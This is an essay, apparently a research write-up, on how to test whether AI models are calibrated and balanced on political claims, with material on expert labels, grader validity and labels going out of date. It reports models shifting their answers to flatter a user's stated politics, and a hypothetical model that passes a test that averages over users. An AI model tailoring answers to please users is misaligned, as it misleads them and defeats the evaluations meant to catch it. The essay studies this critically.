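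Testers can partly deal with this by supplying the evidence. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, asked models to explain paired situations, such as a Black or a white employee being interrupted in meetings. Han then replaced the group names with descriptions of each person's role, and separately added evidence for or against a proposed explanation. Of 32 apparent differences in how a model explained the two cases, 11 or 12 looked less robust after these changes, depending on the version of the test. The rest persisted, which makes them better candidates for bias. However, the measurements varied widely with the grading instructions. For one model's answers to the original prompts, the average difference was 0.938, 0.656 or 0.344 under three sets of instructions.

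### Who seems to be asking

A model can also treat both sides' claims alike in a test and then adjust its answers to please each user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models for this in April, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The prompts either gave no introduction or introduced the user as "a progressive Democrat" or "a conservative Republican".

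With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of questions. This fell to 14–43% when the user was a conservative and rose to 85–93% when the user was a progressive. On a scale of how far a model's answers are from each party's, the shift towards Republicans for the conservative was 0.081, about eight times the 0.010 shift towards Democrats for the progressive.

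The exact ratio means little because the smaller shift averaged roughly zero over four runs, and dividing by a number that close to zero can give almost any result. The models also had less room to move left because they started on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the leftward shift is also small because models already assume a left-leaning user when nobody says otherwise. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time when the user gave no introduction and 87% of the time when the user declared themselves progressive. Some of the rightward shift may also come from models treating "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer.

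These were mostly matters of opinion, where a shift in the answer doesn't contradict the evidence. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found a similar problem with politicised factual questions. Two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, gave more liberal answers to women than to men, and more conservative answers to older users than to younger ones. The researchers sorted the answers by political slant, so the results don't show which users got less accurate answers.

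A model that expresses more confidence in claims its user welcomes could still pass a test of equal errors that averages over users. Suppose it expresses 0.95 confidence in a well-supported claim when the user welcomes it and 0.75 when the user doesn't. If half the test users are progressive and half are conservative, it averages 0.85 on each side's claims, so the gap between the sides is zero. Yet it expresses too little confidence to progressives about nuclear safety and to conservatives about climate change. The tester should calculate the errors separately for each kind of user, and include some users who reveal nothing about their politics.

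### If the labels lean

Comparing errors is only as fair as the labels used to measure them. Suppose the evidence justifies 0.80 confidence in both a claim the left welcomes and a matching claim the right welcomes, but left-leaning labelers record 0.90 for the first and 0.70 for the second. A model that shares their bias and expresses 0.90 and 0.70 gets a perfect score. A model that correctly expresses 0.80 on both is scored as understating the left's claim by 0.10 and overstating the right's by 0.10, so it fails.

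Even innocent mistakes in an answer key can make a confident, correct answer look like overconfidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a trivia question whose key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles. The model correctly said eight, and the scoring marked it wrong. Random mistakes like this would mostly even out between the sides, but mistakes from a shared political lean would not.

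Requiring a program to have equal error rates across groups can't correct the records used to judge it. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a version of this for equalized odds. Suppose the records wrongly mark some qualified people in one group as unqualified, while the other group's records are right. The best program will then seem to make mistakes only in the first group, so equalized odds will rule it out. Comparing only true positive rates avoids the problem under certain conditions, because everyone the records mark as qualified really is qualified.

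A test of political claims could partly avoid reviewer bias by using findings that reviewers accept even though their own side dislikes them. Left-leaning reviewers, for example, have little reason to exaggerate the evidence that nuclear power is safer than coal, and right-leaning reviewers have little reason to exaggerate the evidence on global warming. But such a test would leave out the claims that reviewers from the two sides dispute, where a model's political lean may matter most.

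*Polistemics*, *Poli-Bias* and the auditor study each avoid relying on disputed labels in a different way. *Polistemics* used evidence that its researchers had constructed, so they knew what state it was in. *Poli-Bias* relied only on the principle that the same act deserves the same analysis, whichever country commits it. The auditor study compared a model's answers to the same question from different users. All three can still have other problems, such as a biased grader in the first two. They also can't show whether a model is right about nuclear power, immigration or policing, which is what most users want to know, so tests with reference labels are still needed.

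Tests that supply the evidence can help interpret a gap between the two sides on real-world claims. If a model treats both sides alike in those tests but still shows the gap, how it handles evidence is probably not the main cause. The model may have learned slanted information in training, or the labels may be slanted. The tester would have to recheck the labels to find out which.

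## Where reference labels come from and how far experts agree

Reference labels take a lot of expert time, and the amount depends mainly on what the experts label. Anthropic's test produces 2,700 answers. If each answer makes four checkable claims, and three experts spend 20 minutes each on every claim, labeling all 10,800 claims takes 10,800 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. The next model would make different claims, so the experts would have to repeat much of the work.

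Testers could instead write ten claims for each of the test's 150 topics and label only those. That would take 1,500 hours, and they could reuse the labels for later models. A grader, probably another model, would match each sentence in an answer to the closest claim on the list.

The drawback is that the listed claim may not fit what the answer says. The list might include "Seeking a death sentence costs more than seeking life imprisonment", labelled "firm yes". One model writes that it costs about three times as much, and another that it costs fifty times as much. Both sentences match the listed claim, but the state studies found ratios of 2.5 to 5, so only the first should be labelled "firm yes". Some sentences will match nothing on the list. If that happened with a tenth of the 10,800 claims, labelling them individually would add 1,080 hours.

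Reusable claims also need careful wording. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators decided which claims were worth checking scientifically, and they disagreed most often about claims with more than one possible reading.

### Labels that already exist

The easiest labels to obtain are those that specialists have already published, such as the confidence levels in the US climate assessment or the GRADE ratings in Cochrane's reviews. These are probably also the most trustworthy, because the specialists had read the studies and had to explain their ratings. But such labels exist only where some institution wanted a review, and few political topics have a review that rates each finding. Where the reviewers wrote only prose, someone has to translate it into labels. For example, the National Research Council's "not informative" about deterrence would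 become "open".

A published label can also combine properties that a tester would rather score separately. In the definitions Koneru and colleagues gave their models, "very high" confidence means both strong evidence and high consensus. That scale has no obvious place for strong evidence that many experts still reject.

Standing panels of experts can respond to new questions much faster. The Clark Center for Global Markets regularly polls more than 80 economists in the United States and Europe (Clark Center, *US Economic Experts Panel*). *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed the US panel's first 80 questions. Panelists chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The organisers usually sent them a draft of each statement first so that they could point out vague wording. Since September 2022, the center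 has used only two words for the size of an effect, "measurable" if it has a clear direction and "substantial" if it is large enough to matter.

The economists' level of agreement depends on how one counts. Only 6% of responses opposed the consensus, but about 25% were "uncertain" or gave no opinion, and 30% differed from the most common answer. For example, 54% disagreed with the statement that the Federal Reserve's 2011 policies would add at least 1% to growth in 2012, and 41% were uncertain. Gordon and Dahl count this as consensus because nobody agreed with the statement, but these responses would support a reference label of "leaning no" at most.

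The economists agreed more when there was more research. On questions with a large academic literature, the share of uncertain responses was 25 percentage points lower than on questions with none, and the share opposing the consensus was 8 points lower. This gives some support to using the panel as a stand-in for the evidence. The panel split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and being unsure on whether fracking would significantly increase American manufacturing exports, a question with little research behind it.

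Some votes are easy to misread. One statement was that a tax plan proposed by President Trump "would likely pay for itself" through growth. An economist who thought the plan had a 60% chance of paying for itself could strongly agree with that statement, but the label for "the plan will pay for itself" should then be only "leaning yes". An "uncertain" vote is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the evidence is thin or that the panelist hasn't read it.

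Giving more weight to confident panelists wouldn't necessarily help. Specialists in a question's field were about 0.7 points more confident on the ten-point scale, which supports weighting votes by confidence. But panelists with doctorates from Chicago were about 1.5 points more confident than those with doctorates from Berkeley, other things equal, and that seems a poor reason to count their votes more. pstblog's *explore igmforum* (2016) looked at 7,024 votes and found that confidence rose with distance from the median answer, though mainly because of 25 votes.

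A panel may also be unrepresentative. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects that Gordon and Dahl treated 41 selected economists as if they were the whole profession. In a wider survey, 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage, and the Democratic and Republican voters among them differed considerably on many questions. But some of that disagreement may be about values rather than effects.

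Scientific databases are another source of labels. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases, three in molecular biology and one each in astronomy and nuclear physics. The databases had no verdicts on whole claims, so the team derived them from the curators' decisions. They labeled a claim that one molecule binds to another as supported if the curators had added it in 2025 with at least two publications behind it, and as refuted if the curators had rejected it from the 2020 release. They labeled an object a planet if astronomers had confirmed it, and not a planet if astronomers had later found it to be a false positive.

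Curators keep correcting these records, so the labels account for mistakes in older papers. But there are only two labels, and there is no label for open questions. Curators might also reject a claim because the evidence is too thin, in which case "refuted" is too strong. Nobody maintains a comparable database for immigration or policing.

### Asking new experts

For most political claims, then, testers would have to recruit experts themselves, and experts often disagree. Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Zephyrus-R1*, asked three meteorologists to judge the same 100 claims from weather reports. For each claim, the meteorologists were given another report and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. They didn't have to look for evidence, but the three possible pairs of meteorologists agreed on only 46%, 48% and 57% of the claims.

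Chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 31% to 38% of the claims, and the kappas were between 0.21 and 0.31. One meteorologist said "supported" and another "refuted" on only 10% to 14% of the claims, so most of the disagreement was over when to choose the middle option. Some of it may come from how strict each expert was rather than from different views of the weather.

Yu and colleagues also had three AI models label the claims. The models' majority vote matched the experts' majority vote 67% of the time, which is more often than any two experts matched each other. A majority vote of three is less erratic than one person's labels, so the higher match rate doesn't mean the models are better judges than the meteorologists.

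Clearer claims help experts agree. For *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) recruited ten materials scientists to write 197 claims, for example that a certain alloy becomes a superconductor at a given temperature. The writer of each claim scored its feasibility from −2 (95% confident that it can't be done) to +2 (95% confident that it can), and then a second expert scored it independently. If one score was positive and the other negative, the writer revised the wording, and sometimes the score, and the second expert scored the claim again. The scientists replaced phrases like "low temperature" with exact values.

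Agreement rose from a weighted kappa of 0.56 to 0.74. The weighting penalises large differences much more than small ones, so these figures aren't comparable with the meteorologists'. The 0.74 also doesn't measure fully independent agreement, because the authors had seen the other expert's comments before they changed their scores.

The scientists' expertise was narrower than the team needed. A specialist in superconductors can't reliably judge claims about aerospace alloys, and even within one subfield, scientists tended to write claims that their colleague couldn't assess with confidence. Political topics would probably have the same problem. If each of the 150 topics needed its own three specialists, testers would have to find 450 people, even if each worked only a few hours.

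The specialists will also make mistakes. Florian Brand, an engineer who builds AI evaluations, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* that experts recruited to write hard questions are sometimes slightly wrong, and models now catch some of their errors. Testers could have a model check each label for errors, then send its objections back to the expert.

### Graders trained on expert judgments

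Forum AI, the company that Andy Hall advises, tries to get more out of each expert by training AI graders to imitate them. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe the method, which they tested on AI answers about the news:

1. Senior experts look at real AI answers and explain in interviews what is good or bad about them. The company has done several hundred hours of these interviews.
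2. Staff turn the explanations into written standards, and revise them until other experts can apply them consistently.
3. A separate group of experts labels answers using the standards. A senior expert settles their disagreements. If the disagreement runs deep, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. Engineers adjust an AI grader until its labels match the experts' labels as closely as possible, without changing the standards.

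The table shows results on answers and sources the engineers hadn't used for these adjustments. Krippendorff's alpha can be read like kappa. F1 combines how often the grader is right when it applies a label with how often it applies the label when it should, and a perfect score is 1.

| Judgment | Items | Two experts (alpha) | Grader against the final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What type of source the answer cites | About 150 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
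| Whether a state controls the source | About 150 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | About 160 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | About 100 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These figures are much better than the meteorologists', which suggests that detailed standards help experts agree. The experts agreed least on the direction of political lean, where their agreement was just below the company's minimum of 0.67.

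Goldfarb and colleagues also argue that a capable model can't replace the experts. They asked two AI coding agents to devise their own ways of grading sources. Forum AI's grader agreed with experts on which sources were bad at a kappa of 0.79, while the agents reached 0.30 and 0.03. But the agents had only a minimal description of the task, and they may have done badly mostly because nobody told them Forum AI's definition of a bad source, which includes, for example, commercial content.

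The larger limitation for calibration is that these experts labelled answers rather than claims. Their standards penalise treating strongly and weakly supported claims as equivalent, so the experts must sometimes judge the evidence, but they recorded only whether each answer was neutral. A tester who wanted to know how confident an answer should have been would have to ask them again.

The paper also leaves the grading of factual accuracy, which is at an earlier stage of validation, for later work. But Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of 12,542 chatbot answers contained at least one factual error, with rates ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. These figures may be right, but readers can't yet check how well the grader that produced them matches experts.

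Forum AI has a commercial interest here. According to Blasting News' *Campbell Brown e Forum AI* (2026), the company has raised $3 million and is counting on demand from businesses. The same article reports the company's claim that its graders agree with experts 90% of the time, while the NewsBench article reports 86%. All five of the paper's authors are affiliated with the company. It publishes its standards and validation method but keeps its test prompts secret so that AI companies can't train on them. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't rerun the test as they can Anthropic's.

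Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that who is on a panel determines whether an evaluation is credible, and that well-known experts are harder to pressure because their reputations are at stake. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether another equally qualified panel would have produced different labels. That would be worth testing before anyone trains a model against the labels.

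### Models that read the research themselves

A model could write the labels itself from the papers, without experts. Ai and colleagues tested simple versions of this on 406 of their claims, all from molecular biology. For each claim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read one abstract that experts had cited and decided whether the claim was true. Its answer matched the label 60.3% of the time, and 52.2% of the time when it instead read five abstracts from a search engine.

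The extra reading made things worse mainly because the model treated a lack of support as a refutation. If none of the five abstracts mentioned that two proteins interact, the model tended to conclude that they don't. The same error would be harmful on political questions, since a model that found no study of a policy might report that the policy doesn't work.

Systems that search repeatedly do better. Ai and colleagues built ProClaim, which saves the relevant facts from each paper in a file and keeps searching until a separate judge model rates the evidence sufficient. Its answers matched 52% to 80% of the labels, depending on the database. OpenAI's Codex, a general-purpose agent, ranged from 19% on nuclear physics, where it mostly declined to answer, to 86% on one of the biology databases. Curators had already settled these claims, so a contested claim about policing would probably be harder.

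The choice of model can matter even when every candidate seems good. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reanalysed a trial of a reading programme in 30 American primary schools. The programme's estimated effect on pupils' social studies writing was 0.44 when human graders scored the essays, and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when eight AI models scored the same essays. Changing only the model could therefore raise the estimated effect by 84%. In a second study, of how Russian state television reports economic news, some models reversed the direction of one finding.

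A model's overall accuracy doesn't show how much its labeling errors will bias a result. Yang and Wang simulated a drug trial in which the true effect was 1.0 and an annotator had to read patients' records to find side effects. An annotator who was right 85% of the time and made random mistakes produced an estimate of 0.62. Two others were right about 94% of the time, but their estimates were both further from the true effect. One tended to miss side effects in treated patients and produced an estimate of 0.37, while the other tended to miss them in untreated patients and produced an estimate of 1.43.

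Slanted labels could likewise distort a comparison of a model's errors on left-wing and right-wing claims, even if 94% of the labels are right. Having several models label each claim would reduce mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes they share. It would be safer to have experts recheck a random sample of claims from each side and compare the labelling model's errors on the two samples.

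### Evidence that testers control

Testers can avoid some of these problems by deciding what evidence a model sees, as *Polistemics* did with party positions. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (October 2026), Li, Shung and Stadie took this further by giving models the same question with different parts of the evidence, which they call evidence states. A model answered ten times in each state. They used the share of correct answers as the target for the model's confidence before answering, and trained the model to predict it.

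One case involves a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that only a biopsy can confirm. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

| Evidence shown | Correct answers out of ten | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and physical examination | 4 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
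| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the model was almost certain regardless of what it saw. After training, its confidence stayed at about 0.5 until it saw the biopsy result. On questions that required combining three paragraphs, the untrained model grew more confident with each relevant paragraph, even when it still lacked one it needed. On one type of question, when given two of the three paragraphs, its confidence was 0.71 but it was right only 6% of the time. The trained model's confidence was 0.16.

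This kind of test can detect a failure that an ordinary calibration score misses. The model's average success in the Hirschsprung case is 60%, so a constant output of 0.60 would have been calibrated on average even though it did not depend on the biopsy at all. When each state is compared separately, the average squared error is about 0.25 for the untrained model, 0.11 for a constant 0.60 and 0.02 for the trained model.

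However, the target in this study is how often a particular model gets the answer right, not how strongly the evidence supports the answer. A model that had memorised the case could succeed every time from the history alone. Li and colleagues accept this because they want a model to know when to look for more information, and they note that the same evidence may be enough for one model but not another. But a reference label for a political claim shouldn't depend on which model is answering.

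The method also needs questions with known answers, and the study used only medical cases and questions answerable from Wikipedia. Testers could adapt the design by taking a settled question, such as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, and showing a model invented studies of different quality. They would check only whether the model's confidence changes in the right direction. Experts would still have to say how large the change should be.

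### The claims that benchmarks leave out

People who build benchmarks usually want labels that nobody will dispute, so they look for claims on which experts agree. Costello and colleagues define a good claim as one with high agreement among experts, and they chose subfields of materials science partly because mature fields should have more agreement. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which measures how far scientific papers overstate their results, kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. Ai and colleagues used only claims that curators had accepted or rejected.

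Dropping claims that experts disagree about is reasonable for a test of scientific reasoning, but a calibration score should also show how a model handles contested claims. Suppose experts disagree about a third of 1,500 political claims, and a model's average error is 0.2 steps on the claims they agree about and 1.1 steps on the rest. Its average error over all the claims is 0.5 steps, but it would be scored at 0.2 if the disputed claims were dropped. The dropped claims will also tend to come from the same few subjects, such as immigration or gender, where people most want to know whether they can trust a model.

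Selecting for agreement removes claims that one expert calls well supported and another calls doubtful. It can still keep uncertain claims, because experts can agree that nobody knows the answer. SFBench, for example, has claims spread fairly evenly over its five levels, including the middle one.

Some of the claims that experts disagree on should be dropped. If two economists disagree about "immigration lowers wages" because one means all workers and the other means workers without a high school diploma, the claim needs rewriting, as the materials scientists found with "low temperature". But if they still disagree about the rewritten claim, their disagreement reflects the state of the evidence, and the claim should stay in the test. Testers should choose their claims before they see any ratings, and publish how many they dropped and why.

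### Recording a spread of judgments

Testers who want to keep a disputed claim need a label that can record the dispute. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes its graders as capturing the "central tendency" of expert judgment. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that settling on one label discards ambiguity that may be meaningful, and they plan to record it in future. James and colleagues already keep every score that their eight AI annotators give a claim, and use the average as the label in testing.

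Averaging the experts' labels loses information. If five experts say "firm no" and five say "firm yes", the average is "open", the same as if all ten had said that nobody knows. It is better to record how many experts chose each label.

The ranked probability score can use those numbers with one change. Instead of comparing the answer with a single correct label, it compares the running total of readers with the running total of experts:

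Score = (F₁ − P₁)² + (F₂ − P₂)² + … + (Fₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁)²

The F terms are the readers' running totals, as before. P₁ is the share of experts who chose the first label, P₂ is the share who chose one of the first two, and so on.

Suppose ten experts rate a claim: one says "leaning no", three say "open", five say "leaning yes" and one says "firm yes". The cumulative shares of experts from "firm no" through "leaning yes" are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The table compares using these shares with using only the most common label, assuming that every reader interprets an answer the same way.

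| What readers hear | Score against "leaning yes" alone | Score against all ten experts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm yes | 1 | 0.98 |
| Leaning yes | 0 | 0.18 |
| Open | 1 | 0.38 |
| Leaning no | 2 | 1.18 |
| Firm no | 3 | 2.18 |

"Firm yes" and "open" are equally wrong when scored against the single label. But "open" scores much better against the answers of all ten experts, because three of them chose it and only one chose "firm yes".

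The formula fails when experts are sharply divided. If five say "firm no" and five say "firm yes", any answer that all readers interpret the same way scores 1, whether it is firm or open. The only way to score 0 is to write something so ambiguous that half the readers take it as a firm no and half as a firm yes. A good answer would instead tell every reader that experts are divided and why. So testers should record strong division as a separate label and ask readers whether the answer conveyed it.

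They should also ask the experts for their reasons. Experts can disagree because studies conflict, because the wording is unclear, because some of them are outside their specialism or, as perhaps with the meteorologists, because they differ on where the middle category begins. An AI should pass on to its users only the uncertainty that comes from conflicting studies.

Recording the spread of expert opinion on a claim takes more than three experts. If half of all specialists would call a claim "open", then in a quarter of samples of three, either all or none will call it open. Ten experts per claim would give a much better estimate, but labelling the 1,500 reusable claims would then take 5,000 hours instead of 1,500.

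Testers could save time by starting with three experts and adding seven more only where those three disagree. If they disagreed on 500 claims, the total would be about 2,700 hours. But when one specialist in five dissents from a view, three chosen at random will all agree about half the time, so this shortcut would miss the disagreement on about half of such claims.

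## Who decides what is settled, and for how long

Ten careful experts can still share a mistake, and critics may object to giving any panel the job of writing reference labels. Their argument would run like this:

1. A calibration score needs reference labels, and someone has to judge what each label should be.
2. The judges have political views and blind spots, which affect some of the labels.
3. If developers train models on the score, or governments use it to choose which models to buy, the judges' mistakes reach millions of users.
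4. A symmetry test needs no such judges.
5. So symmetry is the safer standard.

The first and third premises are true. If developers trained every major chatbot on one panel's labels, users would get that panel's mistakes from all of them. Anthropic says it wants Claude to help avoid a "homogenization of views". The second and fourth premises are less certain.

### The judges behind a symmetry test

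Someone chose the 150 topics in Anthropic's test and wrote two positions on each. In choosing topics, testers also decide which questions are settled. If they include a pair on whether vaccines cause autism, they treat it as a question with two sides. They also choose how to word each pair. "Immigration should be lower" could be paired with "immigration should be higher" or with "immigration should stay the same", and a model might pass one pair and fail the other.

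The choice of questions can also determine the result. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, make this point about the panel of economists that Gordon and Dahl studied. On 30% of the questions, no panelist took the side opposite the most common answer. Economists may agree that often, or the organisers may have asked many easy questions, such as whether refusing a vaccine imposes costs on other people. Similarly, a company could raise its model's even-handedness score by adding topics the model already handles well.

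The fourth premise is false as stated, but a weaker version of it holds. People who design a symmetry test decide which questions belong in it, not how confident the answers should be. If they choose a pair badly, the test pushes a model to treat the two sides alike, which helps the side with weaker evidence, whereas a wrong label pushes the model towards a particular falsehood. Whether symmetry is safer depends largely on how biased the labels would be.

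### Whether experts' politics affect their judgments

American academics lean left, though some fields lean much further than others. *Political Language in Economics* (Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, 2022) cites a 2005 study of voter registrations in California that found 2.8 Democrats for every Republican among economists, 6.5 among political scientists, 10.5 among anthropologists and 44 among sociologists. These figures are old, but at those ratios, a tester who picked three people at random from the registered Democrats and Republicans in a field would get no Republicans 40% of the time in economics and 93% of the time in sociology.

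This matters only if politics affects what experts conclude. Gordon and Dahl found no liberal and conservative camps on the economists' panel. But they had looked for separate clusters, and economists could differ politically without forming any. Van Gunten and colleagues instead looked for the single scale that best explained the variation in the answers. It ran from favouring free markets to favouring government intervention and explained 10–12% of the variation. No scale explained as much in 1,000 random reshufflings of the data. Economists with ties to Republican administrations or right-leaning think tanks were closer to the free-market end than those with no party ties.

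Politics therefore seems to explain some of the disagreement, but not most of it. Careful wording may reduce its influence. An overwhelming majority of the panel agreed that President Obama's stimulus package had lowered unemployment, but they were more divided over whether its benefits exceeded its costs, which is harder to estimate and depends partly on values.

Narrow factual estimates can also vary with researchers' politics. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) trained a program to predict economists' politics from phrases in their articles. Economists it rated as left-wing tended to report estimates that favoured left-wing policies. One such estimate is how much top earners' taxable income changes when tax rates change. The most left-wing author's estimate implies a best tax rate of 77%, while the most right-wing author's implies 60%. The team can't show that politics caused this difference.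 Some economists may have moved right because they found that taxes do more damage than they had expected.

A better test would give researchers with different politics the same data. In one such experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams estimated whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes, after stating whether they wanted tougher or looser immigration laws. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, report that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects than teams against it. Five choices about how to analyse the data accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

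The result is weak evidence of bias because it depends heavily on how the data are adjusted. The average estimates of the two camps differed little until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl argue that Borjas and Breznau coded the disciplines in a way that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. With those estimates included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Auspurg and Brüderl ran the analysis in 84 ways and found no clear effect in 81, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny any coding error and stand by their conclusions.

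According to a City Journal article about the experiment, fewer than one in ten of the researchers wanted stricter immigration laws, while half wanted looser ones. If politics does affect estimates, averaging the results of many such teams would not remove the bias, because most of the errors would be in the same direction.

There is also some evidence against a strong effect. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* cites a study of psychology, where most researchers are liberal. Papers with liberal-sounding conclusions were as likely to replicate as papers with conservative-sounding ones. This result is reassuring about published findings, but it doesn't show whether researchers avoid questions whose answers they might dislike.

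The second premise is therefore partly true. Experts' politics probably affects some labels, mostly on policy questions, and probably modestly. Testers could check this by recording each labeller's politics and comparing how left-leaning and right-leaning experts label the same claims.

### Fringe physics and who counts as an expert

A politically balanced panel still needs qualified members, and credentials alone can't identify them. The website viXra hosts physics papers from outside the mainstream. Most of its contributors are qualified scientists who can write in the standard style, according to Collins, Grote and colleagues in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (April 2026). The team gave one customised version of ChatGPT ten viXra papers on gravitational waves, and a second version ten papers on the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of the electromagnetic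 force. They told both chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work.

Two physicists gave each answer to 11 questions a mark out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT's answers scored between 6 and 10, and those from the customised versions scored between 0 and 2. One customised version answered, for example, that gravitational waves are real but are not ripples in spacetime. The non-physicists on the team could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help. The customised chatbots were following instructions, so the study shows how easily someone can slant a chatbot. It does not show how well a model would judge fringe papers by itself.

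Collins and colleagues argue that physicists know which papers to ignore because they have spent years talking face to face with others in their field. This knowledge isn't all written down. In a separate trial, the team asked several chatbots to write up an imaginary discovery involving a neutron star ten times as heavy as the sun. Only one or two pointed out that neutron stars can't be nearly that heavy. None pointed out that the detector could not have identified the other object, a black hole 1,000 times as heavy as the sun.

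On this view, the experts on gravitational waves are the people other researchers in the field accept as experts. That works fairly well in physics, partly because results from a detector can prove the whole community wrong. It is riskier in a field with few decisive tests and a shared political outlook, where colleagues might reject a competent dissenter for the wrong reasons. A tester could reduce the risk by including people from neighbouring fields who use the same methods. For a claim about policing, these might be statisticians who have never worked on crime.

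Accepted experts can also disagree about how confident an answer should be. The physicists' own answer to whether a deeper law of physics could explain the fine-structure constant was that we don't know yet. ChatGPT answered that nobody has explained the constant but a deeper theory probably could. One physicist gave ChatGPT's answer a 6 and the other a 10, the widest gap between their marks for any answer.

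### How labels expire

Official bodies sometimes reverse their advice. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children under three who were at high risk of allergies. It dropped this advice in 2008 because there was no convincing evidence that waiting helped. In 2015, a trial with 640 high-risk infants found that eating peanuts early cut the rate of peanut allergy by about 80%. US guidelines from 2017 recommended introducing peanuts to the infants at highest risk as early as four to six months.

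Scoring answers against the advice in 2000 would have penalised an AI for doubting it. There was little direct evidence either way, so a label based on the evidence would probably have been "open". This is a reason to base labels on the evidence rather than on an official body's recommendations.

Labels that were reasonable when experts wrote them can become outdated too. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the number of steps in the textbook method grows as n². After decades of trying, researchers had found only slight improvements, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could get the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis was that no method could get the exponent below 3 for the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists used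 both hypotheses as standard assumptions when arguing that other problems were hard.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses in October with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and extended it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, but it still refutes the 3SUM hypothesis, which was about the exponent.

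Suppose that in September a tester had labelled the claim "No method solves 3SUM with an exponent below 2" as "firm yes". A model that knew about the new algorithm would have answered "firm no", four steps from the label, and received the worst possible score. The label would have seemed reasonable at the time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many researchers had come to see a closely related problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, and that "the evidence seemed good". A more cautious tester might have chosen "leaning yes", since nobody had proved the hypothesis, but the correct answer would still have been three steps from that label.

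Several labels can also go out of date at about the same time. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists two other well-known hypotheses that researchers announced were false that October, both about how quickly a computer can solve certain logic puzzles. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) found a different fast method for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* and refuted many cases of a more general hypothesis. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted another hypothesis, almost entirely with AI, and listed more than a dozen kinds of problem that researchers had considered hard because of it.

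The proofs that relied on these hypotheses are still correct, but a proof that some problem is hard if 3SUM is hard no longer gives anyone a reason to think that the problem is hard. Each label should therefore list the assumptions and data it depends on, so that testers can find every label that needs rechecking when one of those fails. The same record would help if, for example, researchers found a serious error in a survey behind ten studies of immigration.

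Few political claims will collapse as suddenly as the 3SUM hypothesis did, but many will go out of date. A claim about the price of solar power or the number of illegal border crossings can become false within a year without anyone having made a mistake.

### When the model is right and the label is wrong

An AI may come to judge evidence better than the people who write the labels. Suppose the labels are right about 90% of a set of yes-or-no claims and a model is right about 95%, and their mistakes are independent. The model will disagree with the labels on 14% of the claims and so score 86%, even though it will be right in about 68% of those disagreements. A model that copied the labels would score 100% but be right only 90% of the time, so training on these labels could make the better model worse.

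Anthropic wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and a score like this would discourage that. Testers could instead send each disagreement back to the experts with the model's evidence. In a set of 1,500 claims, the experts would recheck 210. If they settled all of those correctly, the only errors left would be the claims that both the model and the label got wrong, about 0.5% of the total.

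The real figure would be higher, because models learn from what experts write and share many of their mistakes. A fluent but wrong argument could also persuade the experts to change a correct label. The 3SUM result was an easy case because a program could check the proof. No program can check a claim about policing that way, so the experts would need to read the studies the model cites instead of trusting its summary.

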